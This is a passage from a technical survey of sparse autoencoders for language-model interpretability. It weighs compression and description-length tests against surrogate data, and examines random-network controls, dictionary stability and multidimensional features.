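The size of the gap between the real data and the surrogates is more informative than the p-value. Surrogates drawn from the same distribution will differ very little when each contains a million vectors, so the real data could rank first by saving only one bit. A saving of one bit in a thousand would mean that the dictionary was hardly better than covariance alone.

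Using the same learner on both kinds of data matters because SAEs are imperfect compressors. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE's encoder can't always find the best sparse code when a layer has more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once. Under standard conditions, a slower method could recover the features exactly. But an SAE computes its latents by applying a single linear map to the activation vector and then a simple function such as ReLU, which can't give the right answer for every combination of features.

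If the dictionary fails to beat the surrogates, that is therefore weak evidence against sparse features, because the encoder may have missed them. Beating the surrogates is more convincing, especially if the dictionary also beats the Gaussian limit, which no code could do if the data were Gaussian.

### Surrogates with the same lengths

Beating the Gaussian surrogates shows structure beyond covariance, but that structure needn't be sparse. Variation in the vectors' lengths can be enough. The earlier discussion of kurtosis used whitened vectors that were Gaussian except that a random half of them were twice as long. Suppose they have 512 dimensions. If one bit records whether each vector is long or short, we can use a separate Gaussian code for each group. At the same error, this saves about 0.16 bits per dimension compared with a single Gaussian code. After subtracting the bit that records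 length, the saving is about 81 bits per vector, even though the vectors have no sparse features.

A second surrogate can rule out this explanation by matching the lengths. Pick a real activation vector at random, whiten it, and give its length to a random direction:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + V\Lambda^{1/2}\,\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the whitened real vector and $\mathbf{g}$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The surrogate keeps the mean and covariance, and its whitened lengths have the same distribution as the real ones. If the real activations still need fewer bits than the surrogate, their directions must also have structure.

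That structure could still come from a few tokens with massive activations. In the earlier example, 1% of tokens had vectors of length 100 along one direction, and the others had no component along it. A Gaussian code would need about 8 bits per token for this direction to reach a squared error of 0.001, while identifying whether a token is one of the 1% takes 0.08 bits on average. Matching the lengths doesn't remove this advantage, because the surrogate spreads its long vectors over many directions, so it would make sense to remove such tokens before running the test.

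### Sparsity in BERT, TinyStories and GPT models

Deng and colleagues wanted to test directly whether activations are sparse sums of features, because earlier studies had mostly judged dictionaries by how easy their units were to interpret. They fitted a dictionary with non-negative strengths by minimizing the same loss as an SAE, in which $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. In place of an encoder, they used a greedy method that built up each vector by repeatedly picking the direction with the largest dot product and subtracting its contribution, until nothing worthwhile remained.

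The main measure, the normalized loss, divides the final loss by $\lambda$ times the average strength of the strongest feature on each vector. If the reconstruction is perfect, this is roughly the number of active features, with weaker ones counting for less. Three equally strong features give 3, and features with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give 2. Reconstruction error raises the value.

Deng and colleagues first checked the measure on artificial data with known features. In 256 dimensions, they drew 1,024 random directions, made a few of them active on each vector with random strengths, and added a little noise. The normalized loss closely matched the true strength-weighted number of features up to about 20, then levelled off. Counting nonzero strengths gave overestimates.

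They then compared sparse data with three controls:

- **Gaussian:** vectors from a standard normal distribution.
- **Heavy-tailed:** vectors with random directions and lengths from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional enormous values.
- **Random signs:** vectors in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 at random.

The normalized loss clearly separated the sparse data from all three controls, but counting nonzero strengths did not reliably separate the sparse data from the heavy-tailed control. This is a good reason to include a surrogate with matched lengths in any test that counts active latents.

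The normalized loss remained reliable when Deng and colleagues varied the noise, the dictionary size and the number of true features. It was less reliable in 64 dimensions when 20 features were active at once. They also warn that it may do worse if there are far more features than dimensions, because sparse data then start to look Gaussian. A layer could therefore have many sparse features and still fail the test.

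Their first tests on real models used the token embeddings of four small BERT models, three TinyStories models (small models trained on simple children's stories) and several GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. In every case, the normalized loss was much lower than for a standard normal distribution, and the dictionary explained more than 90% of the variance. The number of active features grew more slowly than the width of the model. Some of the features were easy to interpret. For GPT-2's "season" token, the three strongest were about television and radio shows, the seasons of the year and lengths of time.

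They also fitted dictionaries to every layer of the four BERT models, using sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. These dictionaries explained at least 98% of the variance. All the layers were sparse by this measure, and the embeddings were generally the sparsest. Sparsity fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the end.

The results fit the idea of sparse features, but unequal variances in the activations could explain at least part of them. Deng and colleagues scaled all three controls to have identity covariance, so every direction had the same variance. Real activations vary much more in some directions than others, which makes them easier to describe with a few strengths even if they are Gaussian.

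Suppose Gaussian data occupy only 10 of 256 dimensions, with equal variance in each. A dictionary with two opposite directions along each of the 10 axes reconstructs every vector exactly. The total strength averages about 8.0 and the largest strength about 1.9, so the normalized loss is about 4. The same kind of dictionary gives about 67 for a Gaussian that fills all 256 dimensions. By this measure, the 10-dimensional data look much sparser than the standard normal control, although they have no structure beyond their covariance.

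A Gaussian surrogate would remove this problem, but no later study seems to have repeated the measurement with one. McCann's SAEs reconstructed covariance-matched surrogates well, but that result doesn't show how many bits or active latents real activations would save at equal error. Even if real activations needed fewer bits or latents than the surrogates, the structure responsible might not come from training, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar interpretability scores for SAEs on trained and random networks.

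### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

Description length can also help to choose between dictionaries, because it counts both the extra bits a larger dictionary requires and the bits a sparser code saves. The idea appeared in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, which proposed defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations. The note writes the activations as a sparse code multiplied by a dictionary. The total information is the sum of the bits needed for both, estimated from a histogram of their entries, where common values take few bits and rare values take many.

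The researchers tried this on artificial data. They projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions and fitted dictionaries of different sizes. When they plotted error against total information, the best solutions had the true number of features and also recovered those features best. The curves seemed to "bounce" at that number, since larger dictionaries took more information. The researchers suggest that finding such a bounce in real activations would be significant evidence for "real features", but they ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments from a lab meeting.

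Total information was less useful on real activations. When Bricken and colleagues looked for a way to judge their SAEs later that year, they found that it generally did not track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were. An SAE with hundreds of active latents and a small error could have lower total information than a sparser one. They instead used a combination of other checks, including inspecting the latents and measuring how often they fired.

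One possible reason is the number of bits needed to describe what the SAE leaves out. If we also have to encode the error, halving the typical error in every dimension of a 512-dimensional layer saves 512 bits per vector. At about 18 bits per active latent, as in the earlier example, that is enough to encode 28 more active latents. When accuracy saves this many bits, a dense code can easily give a shorter total description.

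Cunningham and colleagues saw no sign of a preferred solution either. The error changed smoothly as they varied the sparsity penalty, with no bump or knee. They took this as some evidence against a single correct way to decompose the activations, but said confirming it would take many more experiments. They didn't test directly for the bounce, which appeared in experiments that varied the dictionary's size and counted the bits needed to describe it.

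### Fixing the error first

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, avoid trading accuracy against bits by fixing the error in advance. They treat an SAE as a way for a sender to transmit the active latents to a receiver, who uses the decoder to rebuild the activation vector. They choose an acceptable error, train several SAEs that meet it, reduce the precision of the latents as far as the error allows, and keep the SAE with the shortest description. The error can be the squared error of the reconstruction or how much worse the model predicts text.

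Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes directly on the images, all with nearly the same reconstruction error. The narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits or patterns like principal components. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that many digits could share. In this experiment, the shortest code also seemed the most sensible, though they judged this by looking at the latents.

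This result needn't conflict with the failure that Bricken and colleagues reported. Holding reconstruction error constant prevents an SAE from scoring better only because it is more accurate. But digits are much simpler than language model activations, and the description-length study didn't repeat the whole procedure on a language model.

It did estimate the cost of a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, using the upper bound

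$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D),$$

where $L_0$ is the average number of active latents, $B$ is the number of bits for each strength and $D$ is the size of the dictionary. With 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each strength, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. Recording all 768 coordinates at 7 bits each would take 5,376.

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance. If all 768 principal components had equal variance, the Gaussian limit for describing the data with a 7% error would be 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,473 bits. Unequal variances can only lower this limit. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from accepting a 7% error, not from sparsity.

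The SAE's code also shrinks from 1,405 bits to about 1,100 if it leaves out the order of the latents. The Gaussian limit would fall to that level if half the components had about 13 times the variance of the other half. Real variances may well be more uneven. In Delisle and Tan's measurements of layer 6 of GPT-2, the first component had about 30 times the average variance, even with the first position of each text excluded. Knowing how often each latent is active would shorten the sparse code further, so these estimates don't settle which code is better. But they do show why a code shorter than the one for raw coordinates isn't evidence of structure beyond covariance.

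### When fewer bits and fewer latents disagree

Sparsity and description length can favour different dictionaries. In the example with two features, each is active on 10% of tokens. One dictionary could have a latent for each feature. Another could have a latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and a third for both together. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. Following Ayonrinde and colleagues, we can count the bits for each latent separately:

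| Tokens with both features | Active latents, two-latent dictionary | Bits | Active latents, three-latent dictionary | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent features) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

The three-latent dictionary always has fewer active latents, so a sparsity penalty would favour it even when the features are independent, but description length favours it only when the features occur together often enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that minimizing description length could therefore prevent some unnecessary feature splitting.

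But when two features are strongly correlated, description length also favours a single latent for both, and that latent may be polysemantic. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study this problem in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, measuring rate by the number of active latents. Suppose that two concepts have perpendicular directions and always occur together. A single latent pointing along their sum can reconstruct both, whereas a monosemantic dictionary needs two active latents. If only one latent can be active, the monosemantic dictionary has to leave out a concept.

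Requiring a dictionary to be more monosemantic provably never reduces the number of active latents it needs at a given error, and may increase it. In a simplified model, each active latent removed from a monosemantic dictionary's representation adds exactly one unit of squared error. A monosemantic dictionary can become less efficient as concepts occur together more often. The shortest description of a layer may therefore come from a partly polysemantic dictionary, even when the true concepts are sparse.

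The best code may use small groups of directions as its units, rather than single directions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group directions into blocks, each of which is either off or free to take any combination of values. This could suit a concept that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve. If a concept needs two coordinates, a dictionary of 4,096 separate latents might use 12 bits to identify each latent and 8 for its value, or 40 bits for both. With the same directions grouped into 2,048 pairs, we need 11 bits to identify the pair and 16 for its two values, or 27 in total.

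On activations from DINOv3, a vision model, Fel and colleagues found that all three of their block methods gave shorter descriptions than SAEs. The concepts the blocks recovered typically had two to four dimensions. The researchers also tested the methods on artificial data built by adding up known shapes such as circles and spheres. The blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for the latents of an ordinary SAE, which broke the shapes into pieces. So compression can also help decide what kind of unit to look for. An SAE that beats the Gaussian surrogates might still describe multidimensional features like these poorly.

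### Whitening before training an SAE

Whitening experiments also suggest that the most accurate sparse code isn't always the most useful one. Sarawatula and Klindt whitened the activations before the SAE's encoder and reversed the whitening after the decoder. They measured reconstruction error in the original coordinates, but applied the sparsity setting to latents computed from the whitened activations. The settings they list give 20 pairs of SAEs, with and without whitening, across two models, two dictionary sizes and five sparsity settings.

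Whitening improved the accuracy of classifiers that used a single latent but slightly worsened the reconstruction. The model also predicted text slightly less well from the reconstructed activations, with its score falling from 0.98 to 0.95 for SAEs with a sparsity penalty and from 0.99 to 0.97 for those with a fixed number of active latents.

SAEs with a sparsity penalty improved greatly on two tests that involve changing the activations. The score for targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether removing a few latents affects only the intended topic, rose from 0.02 to 0.10. The score for removing unwanted associations, such as the one between gender and profession, rose from 0.18 to 0.27. Neither score changed significantly for SAEs with a fixed number of active latents.

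The comparison at a fixed number of active latents is fairer, because whitening rescales the activations and may change the effect of a penalty of the same strength. The penalized SAEs may therefore have differed in sparsity as well. Their perturbation score also rose from a very low starting point, and even after whitening it was below the 0.14 average of the unwhitened SAEs with a fixed number of active latents.

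With the same number of active latents, the whitened SAEs had more accurate single latents but larger reconstruction errors than the unwhitened ones. They would probably need more bits to reach the same error, so choosing by description length would favour the unwhitened SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitened SAEs may use part of the code to represent noise, because whitening gives every direction equal importance. The result also depends on measuring squared error in the original coordinates, which gives little weight to a concept along a low-variance direction, even if a single latent represents it well.

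## What does better compression leave unproved?

If a sparse dictionary describes a layer's activations in fewer bits than Gaussian surrogates need, the activations have structure beyond their covariance. This does not show that training created the structure, or that the learned directions matter. Another dictionary might compress the activations equally well, and the code might leave out something important. Researchers can test for all of these problems, but each needs a different control.

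### Structure that was already in the text

Because text consists of discrete tokens, even an untrained network's activations have some sparse structure. At the input of a Pythia model, the activation vector depends only on the current token. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so identifying the token takes at most 15.6 bits and determines the vector exactly. Encoding a Gaussian surrogate to within any small error would take far more bits. The saving would be just as large if the model assigned each token a random vector.

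Random weights can carry this structure into later layers. If an activation vector is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ has few nonzero entries, then multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The dictionary is now $WD$, but the strengths in $\mathbf{z}$ are the same, so the new vectors need no more active latents than the old ones.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues measured the effect in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before training, and in others they replaced each trained weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector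 each time a token appeared, even when the token repeated.

To score 100 latents from each SAE, a language model explained each latent and then judged, from the explanation, whether the marked tokens in a text activated it. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest models, trained networks scored more clearly above random ones.

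Every SAE in the main experiments kept 32 latents active from a dictionary 64 times as wide as the layer, so for a given model the codes take about the same number of bits. The SAEs generally explained a share of variance for the random networks that was closer to the trained network's share than to the control's. By this rough measure, the random networks' activations were nearly as compressible as the trained network's.

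A random network may also make data look sparser than it is. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and Gaussian data through an untrained two-layer MLP. At the same accuracy, SAEs found much sparser codes for the sparse data than for the Gaussian data before the MLP, but the difference was small afterwards.

Bricken and colleagues had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion, that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys what the model has learned. An SAE trained on the shuffled model had many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, and the researchers could not make sense of them.

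These findings are compatible because a latent that fires on one token is easy to explain, so it gets a high autointerpretability score without representing anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found the same kind of latent when they measured the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. This entropy is 0 bits when all the activity is on one token and 3 bits when it is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks the entropy rose with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

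The downstream effects of latents give the best reason to think that SAEs on trained networks find something the network learned, because SAEs train without access to those effects. Bricken and colleagues gave a language model an explanation of a latent or neuron and asked whether that latent or neuron should make a particular next token more likely. The model answered correctly 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

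We could measure how much of the compression comes from training by repeating the surrogate test on a network with randomized weights. Each network needs its own surrogates because the two have different covariance matrices. If the dictionary saves 300 bits per vector on the trained network and 250 on the random one, only the 50-bit difference is evidence that training had an effect. A difference near zero wouldn't prove that the network had learned nothing, since training could replace simple structure with more abstract structure that is equally compressible. Measuring the token entropy and downstream effects of the latents would help distinguish these cases.

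### Random dictionaries

SAEs with partly random dictionaries can score almost as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the writing directions are random and fixed, while the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the writing directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
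- **Frozen encoder:** the reading directions are random and fixed, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. The headline scores were close:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Autointerpretability (accuracy) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
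| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAE's scores for variance and for changing facts come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. A writing direction that starts at $\mathbf{r}$ can move to $0.8\mathbf{r}+0.6\mathbf{t}$, where $\mathbf{t}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$, and its cosine similarity with $\mathbf{t}$ is then 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot.

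The strictly frozen versions did much worse on some tests. The frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and the frozen encoder 60%. The frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts, and the frozen encoder scored 0.63. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an autointerpretability score above 0.7.

Strict freezing did little harm to concept prediction. In one comparison, the frozen decoder and the full SAE both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. But this test uses only the latents' activity, which the encoder computes, so freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn. When the encoder is frozen, the test still picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and among so many random directions a few will separate the examples fairly well by chance. Korznikov and colleagues make the same point about large dictionaries.

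There is strong evidence that standard scores are too easy to achieve, but only weak evidence that learned directions don't matter. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. The compression test separates the frozen-decoder SAE from the full SAE more clearly. With equal numbers of latents and active latents, their codes take about the same number of bits, but the frozen decoder leaves 42% of the variance unexplained and the full SAE leaves 15%. A random dictionary doesn't have to be sent, because the receiver can generate it from the same random seed. Sending the learned dictionary at 16 bits per number takes about 2.7 billion bits, or 5.4 bits for each of the 500 million training tokens, which is small for such a large reduction in error.

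### Why a random dictionary is not a random rotation

Randomly rotating the data leaves its sparse structure intact, because the best dictionary rotates with the data. A frozen random dictionary can't adapt to the data, so its error shows how much an SAE can achieve just by having many directions and choosing a few for each token.

A two-dimensional example shows how a dictionary can compress better than a rotated basis. A vector halfway between the rotated basis's two perpendicular axes is 45 degrees from both, so keeping only one coordinate loses half the vector's squared length. In a dictionary of 36 directions spaced 10 degrees apart, some direction is within 5 degrees of any vector, so using a single active latent loses less than 1% of the squared length. This holds for any two-dimensional data, including Gaussian data with no features.

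Large dictionaries cover the space less completely in thousands of dimensions, but they can still reconstruct much of the data without finding the true features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active in each vector. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, which keeps exactly the $K$ most active latents on every vector, recovered 43%.

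When all the features were equally common, the fixed-$K$ SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three again recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features, and the other three failed because of their training methods.

These data are also close to Gaussian. With 20 features active at once, the projection onto a random direction has excess kurtosis well below 1. An SAE might explain nearly as much variance in a Gaussian surrogate, so explaining 71% of the variance here isn't necessarily evidence of compression beyond covariance. The surrogate test would be informative on this dataset because we know the right answer.

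### A task where a random dictionary fails

In an October 2026 study, Yang and colleagues found a clear advantage for learned directions. They used SAE latents to match symbols that mean the same thing in different systems, such as one theorem written for two proof assistants. They compared a public SAE for Gemma-2-9B with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity.

The method gives more weight to rare latents. If a latent is active on $n$ of $N$ symbols, its weight is $\ln\frac{N}{1+n}$, or zero if that is negative. Among 1,000 symbols, a latent that is active on 900 gets a weight of 0.1 and one that is active on three gets 5.5. The table shows the average of 1/rank for the correct match:

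| Match | Original activations | Random dictionary, weighted | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.650 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.454 | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

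The weighted random dictionary did worse than the original activations on every task, and far worse than the weighted SAE on most. But the SAE without weighting often did badly too, and for Chinese it was worse than the weighted random dictionary. Learned directions seem to help here because their rare latents have specific meanings. A random direction can also be active on only a few symbols, but those symbols may have nothing in common.

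The matching task exposes a difference that concept prediction misses, perhaps because it compares whole codes and so needs thousands of informative latents. Predicting a concept takes only one good latent out of tens of thousands. The baselines may also differ. Korznikov and colleagues trained the parts they didn't freeze, while Yang and colleagues don't mention any training for their random dictionary. If it had none, it was a weaker baseline.

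A good control would train the encoder but keep the decoder strictly frozen, with random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations. The learned dictionary should need fewer bits than this control at the same error and do better on a task that uses the whole code. The comparison should also include a frozen encoder, to test whether the learned reading directions matter.

### Dictionaries that split the same data differently

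A larger dictionary often divides one latent into several more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. When their base64 latent split into three, one responded more to letters and another to digits. They couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text. So at least some of these divisions reflect real differences that researchers hadn't thought to look for.

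But splitting also makes it unclear how many features there are. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Latents can also merge as the dictionary grows, so the divisions don't form a neat hierarchy. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would converge on an ideal set of features, with similar features in tight clusters, and that smaller dictionaries would give a coarser summary of that set. Confirming this would require evidence that different dictionaries approach the same set, which better compression alone doesn't provide.

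Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with a sparsity penalty varied less between seeds than those with a fixed number of active latents, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

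The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched latents one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both methods chose the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B, the shares were:

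| Training vectors | SAE with a sparsity penalty | SAE that limits active latents across a batch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 million vectors, so a dictionary's compression can stop improving while many of its directions are still changing. Paired latents whose similarity fell below the threshold could represent quite different things. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

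These percentages may overstate the agreement. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, such as number 2,782 in each. With thousands of latents, this is very unlikely to happen by chance unless the SAEs began with the same initial weights, in which case part of the overlap comes from that shared starting point. The study also doesn't report how well two SAEs match when both use 500 million vectors but different seeds, so it is unclear how high the percentages could go.

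### How serious is the disagreement?

The unstable latents may not matter much. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs across seeds, models, layers and dictionary sizes. The latents that recurred carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns.

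The unstable latents tended to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces from run to run, even though their individual directions changed. PCA has the same ambiguity when components have equal variance, but a sparse dictionary was supposed to determine the axes. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable SAEs by pooling distinct features from several runs, without reducing the variance explained.

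There is also evidence that dictionaries from different models agree. For each latent in their main dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found the latent with the most similar activity in a dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different seed. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The comparison favored latents because each was matched against 4,096 candidates, and each neuron against only 512. Even so, a median correlation of 0.72 would be very unlikely if the two dictionaries had nothing in common.

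### When a sparse dictionary is unique

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2015) gives sufficient conditions for sparse data to determine a dictionary. Suppose that each data vector is a combination of at most $k$ directions from a dictionary. One condition is that two different combinations of at most $k$ directions never give the same vector, which is equivalent to any $2k$ of the directions being linearly independent. The data must also include enough examples of enough different combinations. Any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data exactly, with at most $k$ active latents for each vector, must then have the same directions up to order and scale.

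The three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, illustrate the first condition. If only one feature is active at a time, the condition holds, because any two of the directions are linearly independent. The data then lie along three lines, which give the feature directions. If two features can be active at once, the condition requires four linearly independent directions, which a plane can't contain.

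Features also need to occur in different combinations to be identified. Suppose two features are always active together but their strengths vary independently. Their contributions fill part of a plane, and many pairs of directions can describe them with two active latents. Tokens with only one of the features active would fix that feature's direction, but there are none. *From Approximation to Emergence* states more generally that if two features always occur together, no method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

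Real SAEs are far from meeting the conditions for these guarantees. The number of samples required grows with the number of possible combinations of latents, and there are about $2^{98}$ ways to choose 10 latents from 4,096. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary could still be unique with much less data. The theorem's assumption of exact reconstruction is a more serious problem, because a typical SAE leaves perhaps 15% of the variance unexplained. Many different dictionaries could reach that error with the same number of bits.

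The artificial data from Korznikov and colleagues have 100 dimensions, where any 100 random directions are almost certain to be linearly independent. The first condition therefore holds as long as no more than 50 features are active at once, and given enough data, the true dictionary would be the only exact solution. Three of the four SAEs still learned other dictionaries, which reconstructed the data only approximately.

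More data will not make SAEs learn the same features unless the best dictionary is unique. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data eventually agree, but their proof assumes that all the best dictionaries have the same features and that training finds one of them. Neither assumption follows from good compression.

As a control, researchers should train several dictionaries with different seeds and text samples but nearly the same description length, and report which latents recur. They should also run the same matching procedure on dictionaries trained on Gaussian surrogates, to see how many matches arise without real features. If the latents that don't recur still span the same subspace in every run, researchers can interpret that subspace without labeling its individual directions.

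### Variation that a sparsity penalty removes

A sparse code can discard a large part of a concept if the concept is spread thinly over many directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show this with a simple model of text in which a language model reasons step by step. They write its activation vector as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1+b\mathbf{g}.$$

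The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ represents a cue that often accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait". The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything else that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is Gaussian, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over $m$ other directions.

Suppose the dictionary is perfect, with one latent for each of these perpendicular directions. The code minimizes the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total activity, so it moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate with magnitude below $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue is a single large coordinate, so it stays nonzero. Each coordinate of $b\mathbf{g}$ has a standard deviation of $b/\sqrt{m}$, so when $m$ is large almost all of them become zero.

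For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9, or 81% of its squared length. The share that the rest keeps depends on how many directions it occupies:

| Directions | Share of average squared length kept |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 400 | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.04% |

The cue and the rest contribute equally to the activation vector in every row, but in the last row the code contains almost nothing but the cue. Ma and colleagues prove that the loss worsens exponentially with the number of directions, and give a similar result for codes that keep a fixed number of latents. They call the model intentionally simplified and use it mainly to motivate their experiments.

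In those experiments, the researchers selected latents that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45–90% of the latents. For the rest, they used a language model to search for text without reasoning that would activate the latent, and for paraphrases of reasoning that would not activate it. No latent met their full definition of a reasoning feature.

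This is good evidence that many apparent reasoning latents respond to cues. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because the models might not represent reasoning in general at those layers, in which case the sparse code didn't discard it.

Some dense variation survives in practice, as Sun and colleagues' study of dense latents shows. How much is lost also depends on the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ would preserve more of this variation but require many more active latents, and a dense code such as PCA might then describe the variation in fewer bits.

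### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts don't fit into a single direction, however much data an SAE is trained on. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into simpler parts. Those parts could either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never be active together, like separate indicators for French and German.

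Days of the week are their clearest example. A network could place day $j$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\right),$$

so that the days form a circle in order. If all the days are equally common, both coordinates have variance ½ and they are uncorrelated, so PCA has no basis for choosing axes. The coordinates still depend on each other, because a value near 1 for one means that the other must be near zero. Moving forward two days is a rotation by two-sevenths of a turn, which uses both coordinates.

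Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions or activity patterns. They reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and plotted the result. They found circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

Good compression can hide this structure. A dictionary with one latent for each day reconstructs the circle exactly with a single active latent, and naming the day takes 2.8 bits. A Gaussian surrogate takes 6.6 bits even with a 1% error, so the seven latents would easily pass the surrogate test. Each would also be monosemantic. But seven separate latents wouldn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, and a network needs that order to count days.

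Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Changing the circular representation inside these two models gave evidence that they use it to work out the answer. GPT-2 has a circle too, but it got only 8 questions right, and guessing would get about 7. So finding a clear geometric pattern in a model is not enough to show that the model uses it for a given task.

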